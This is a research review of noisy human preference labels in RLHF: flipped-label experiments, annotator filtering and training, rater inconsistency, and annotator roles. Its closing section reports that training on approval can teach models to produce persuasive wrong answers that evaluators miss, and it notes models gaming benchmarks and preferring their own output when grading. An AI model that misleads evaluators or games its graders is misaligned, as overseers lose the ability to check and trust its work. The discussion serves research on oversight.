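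Researchers can test these predictions by deliberately adding errors to labels and training models on them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained 56 reward models on comparisons from Anthropic's public collection, after reversing between none and half of the choices. For the smaller of two kinds of model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the choices were reversed. For the larger, it halved at 33%. The simple formula predicts that it halves at 25%.

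Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, understated the effect of the errors. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but changed which answer it scored higher in 11% of the test comparisons. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose with more errors, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

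Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than picking at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

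When Wu reversed the 30% of choices with the clearest winner, the signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% that were closest nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people make most of their mistakes on close calls. But Wu reversed all of the close choices, which is more like a shared error than ordinary carelessness, since someone who guesses on close calls still gets half of them right.

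Two other studies compared random errors with systematic ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) trained language models directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It flipped choices either at random or according to the answers' length, the latter to imitate evaluators who favour short answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings, some of which it replaced with random ones. The studies used different tests, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within each study.

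| Study | Damage to the labels | Accuracy without damage | Accuracy with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 20% flipped at random | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Cho and colleagues | 20% flipped according to length | 63.3% | 54.3% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 25% replaced at random | 84.3% | 80.4% |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 50% replaced at random | 84.3% | 75.7% |

The same number of wrong labels did over 20 times as much damage to accuracy when they followed a pattern. Statistical corrections didn't reliably fix this. One training method designed for noisy labels did worse than the ordinary method when at least 20% of the choices were flipped according to length.

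Some systematic errors do little harm. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted the ratings systematically instead of replacing them, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, probably because a consistent shift mostly preserves the order of the answers. Developers should therefore worry less about evaluators who are all a little too generous than about evaluators who all prefer the same irrelevant feature.

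Cai and Li tested filtering on 400 simulated annotators who varied in how often they chose at random. Dropping the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by one to six points. Dropping too many made the model worse because too little data remained. The best cut-off was stricter when more annotators were careless.

The gain also depended on how well the filter could identify careless annotators. In one set of runs, training on everyone's choices gave a win rate of 58%, filtering raised it to 64%, and a filter that knew each annotator's true attentiveness raised it to 67%. The method relies on one model being stronger than the other, so when both answers came from the same model, the filter couldn't identify careless annotators and didn't improve the win rate.

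The simulated annotators made only random errors, which favors filtering. None of these experiments used labels from people before and after a course, so they show how much better labels help the model, but not how much of that gain training evaluators can produce.

### Careless or just different?

Real preference data seem to contain many errors. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) estimates that between 15% and 42% of the choices in several public collections are wrong. At 42%, a developer needs almost 40 times as many labels, according to the formula. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds such noise whatever the source of the labels, and says that complex or ambiguous prompts tend to produce more disagreement.

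Some of this apparent error is probably a difference in taste, because treating the majority's answer as correct also makes careful evaluators with minority tastes look wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tried to separate real differences of opinion from careless or improvised answers by looking for people who contradicted themselves. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and a chatbot offers to help. Another, asked how harmful it is to request ways of overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, gave one wording of the request 100 and another 0.

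Such extreme cases were a minority. When people rated two requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. There were only three such pairs of requests.

To find out whether inconsistent people affect the overall verdict, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much each person's harm ratings varied within a subject such as privacy:

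inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the subject / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings

They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the verdicts stricter as well as more consistent.

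The effect of filtering may be smaller than that figure suggests. In the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. If there were 150 prompts, the 18.6% would roughly match the two counts added together, and filtering out the less consistent half would have changed only about 11% of verdicts.

It's also unclear whether the filter keeps the better judges. Someone who calls everything about self-harm dangerous will score as very consistent, while someone who distinguishes a request for help from a request for methods will look less consistent because their ratings vary more. Giving people the same item twice avoids this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

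Two of their other results count against relying on filtering. Age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so recruiters can't use these traits to screen for it. Inconsistency also varied more than four times as much between topics as between people. If nearly everyone is inconsistent about a topic, replacing the annotators won't help much, but clearer instructions or worked examples might. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

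Asking people for their reasons is another way to tell a considered opinion from a careless one, but it is less reliable than it seems. In a separate experiment, Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. People failed to object 91% of the time. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet. Some people noticed the switch but said nothing at the time, so people were probably fooled less than 91% of the time. Still, a fluent justification is weak evidence that someone had a good reason when they chose. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they decide, which a training course could easily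 teach.

### Whose view should a rating express?

Whether a dissenting evaluator is making a mistake also depends on what the developer wants from the ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider, provide independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise some authority over the system on behalf of the public. The last column of the table applies Coyne's argument to an evaluator who consistently disagrees.

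| Role | Question to the annotator | Whom to recruit | What to do about a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who predict the developer's choices well | Teach or remove them |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose correct? | People who know the subject | Check whether they are right |
| Evidence about a community | Would people here find this offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Count them |
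| Authority | Should the system be allowed to say this? | A random or representative sample | Give them their vote |

Coyne places OpenAI's work by Ouyang and colleagues in the first row because they said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers made sense for that purpose. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which is closer to asking for evidence. This may be one reason the crowdworkers agreed less often with the company's researchers.

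Problems arise when a developer mixes conflicting roles. If it wants to know what the public finds offensive but drops every evaluator who disagrees with its staff, it will learn what its staff find offensive. It might also present the result as the public's judgement, and so appear to share responsibility for decisions it made itself. Coyne notes that many instructions don't make clear whose standard annotators should apply, so some may follow company policy while others follow their own conscience.

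Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate questions. A company can choose its chatbot's tone itself, but choosing the right dose of a medicine requires evidence, and deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed political question may require public authority. Separate ratings cost more, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh them when they conflict. Few contractor pools could provide public authority, because people who are free at short notice and work fast enough to keep their place aren't a representative sample of the public.

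### Removing dissenters or converting them

Filtering and training can both hide disagreement among evaluators. Suppose 80 of 100 evaluators think a joke about an ethnic minority is acceptable and 20 think it is harmful, and the developer's gold item lists "acceptable" as the correct answer. A filter would remove the 20, while a training course would teach them to mark such jokes as acceptable. Either way, the reward model is trained on unanimous ratings, with no record that anyone objected.

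Filtering and training differ in what the developer can still find out. Suppose ten of the 100 evaluators recognise a coded insult that the others miss, and eight of those ten are among the 20 who objected to the joke. Before filtering, a panel of five has about a 41% chance of including someone who recognises the insult. Removing the 20 objectors leaves only two such people among 80, and the chance falls to about 12%. Training keeps all ten, so the developer still benefits from what they know on questions the course didn't cover. A dissenter in a course can also argue with the trainer, who may realise that the standard is wrong.

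Filtering also has advantages, because the people who remain give their own opinions rather than ones they have learned to give. If the developer later asks a trained group whether a similar joke is acceptable, it may mistake their answers for independent confirmation of its policy. With a filter, the developer at least has a record of how many people failed the item. Filtering is also fairer to someone who thinks the policy is wrong and would rather leave than apply it every day. When dissenters are simply mistaken, as with an invented citation, the developer loses nothing by correcting them and may lose little by removing them.

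The developer can also keep a varied panel and use its disagreements. If the developer records that 20% of evaluators found the joke harmful, it can treat the joke differently from one that nobody minded. For instance, it could send for review any answer that at least 20% of a group call harmful, even if the majority approves.

This requires more ratings per answer, because if 20% of the population would call an answer harmful, a panel of five will include none of those people about a third of the time. Even with a varied panel, the manager still has to check for careless work by showing dissenters an item again and seeing whether they give the same answer. A developer that needs both consistency and variety could ask each evaluator what the policy requires and, separately, what they think themselves. It can then train evaluators on the first question without teaching them an answer to the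 second.

### When models outrun their judges

Even a careful and varied panel can miss errors that a model has learned to hide. Wu cites a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as evidence that training on human approval can teach models to mislead people. This can happen without anyone intending it, because answers that fool evaluators earn the same reward as answers that deserve approval.

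Suppose 90% of a model's wrong answers contain obvious mistakes, and evaluators catch 80% of these answers. The other 10% are persuasive, and evaluators catch only 30% of them. In each round, the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those the evaluators approved.

| | Wrong answers that are persuasive | Wrong answers that evaluators catch |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 75% |
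| After one round | 28% | 66% |
| After two rounds | 58% | 51% |
| After three rounds | 83% | 39% |

The evaluators spot each kind of mistake as well as before, but they now catch about half as many of the model's wrong answers. They would still catch 75% of the wrong answers in gold items written at the start. To notice the decline, the manager needs new gold items made from the current model's answers and checked by experts with enough time and the right tools.

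Filtering on those new items helps if some evaluators can already tell when a persuasive answer is misleading. Otherwise, someone has to work out how the answers mislead people and teach evaluators to notice it. Experts can fall behind models too, as did the physicists whose answer keys contained errors that a model had avoided.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried using evaluators with experience of the work they grade. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers graded the results by the standard they expect of human work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

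Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, in a second round of hand grading in November. Automated tests had missed this difference. The two models were rated about equal at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, though neither met the standard for employees in the hand grading.

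With only 11 tasks, part of the 17-point gap between the two models could be luck. If the difference between them typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the average would have a standard error of about six points, and the gap would be hard to explain by luck alone. A different employer with different tasks might still rank the models the other way round.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can differ from real work. Many measure progress over earlier AI systems instead of comparing models with people, many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the test. Epoch's staff could judge work that is hard to grade because they do these tasks regularly and know what a finished piece of work needs, but grading this way takes more work than running most standard benchmarks. Replacing the staff with AI graders could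 bring the problem back, since the models in the November round preferred their own output to better work by people.
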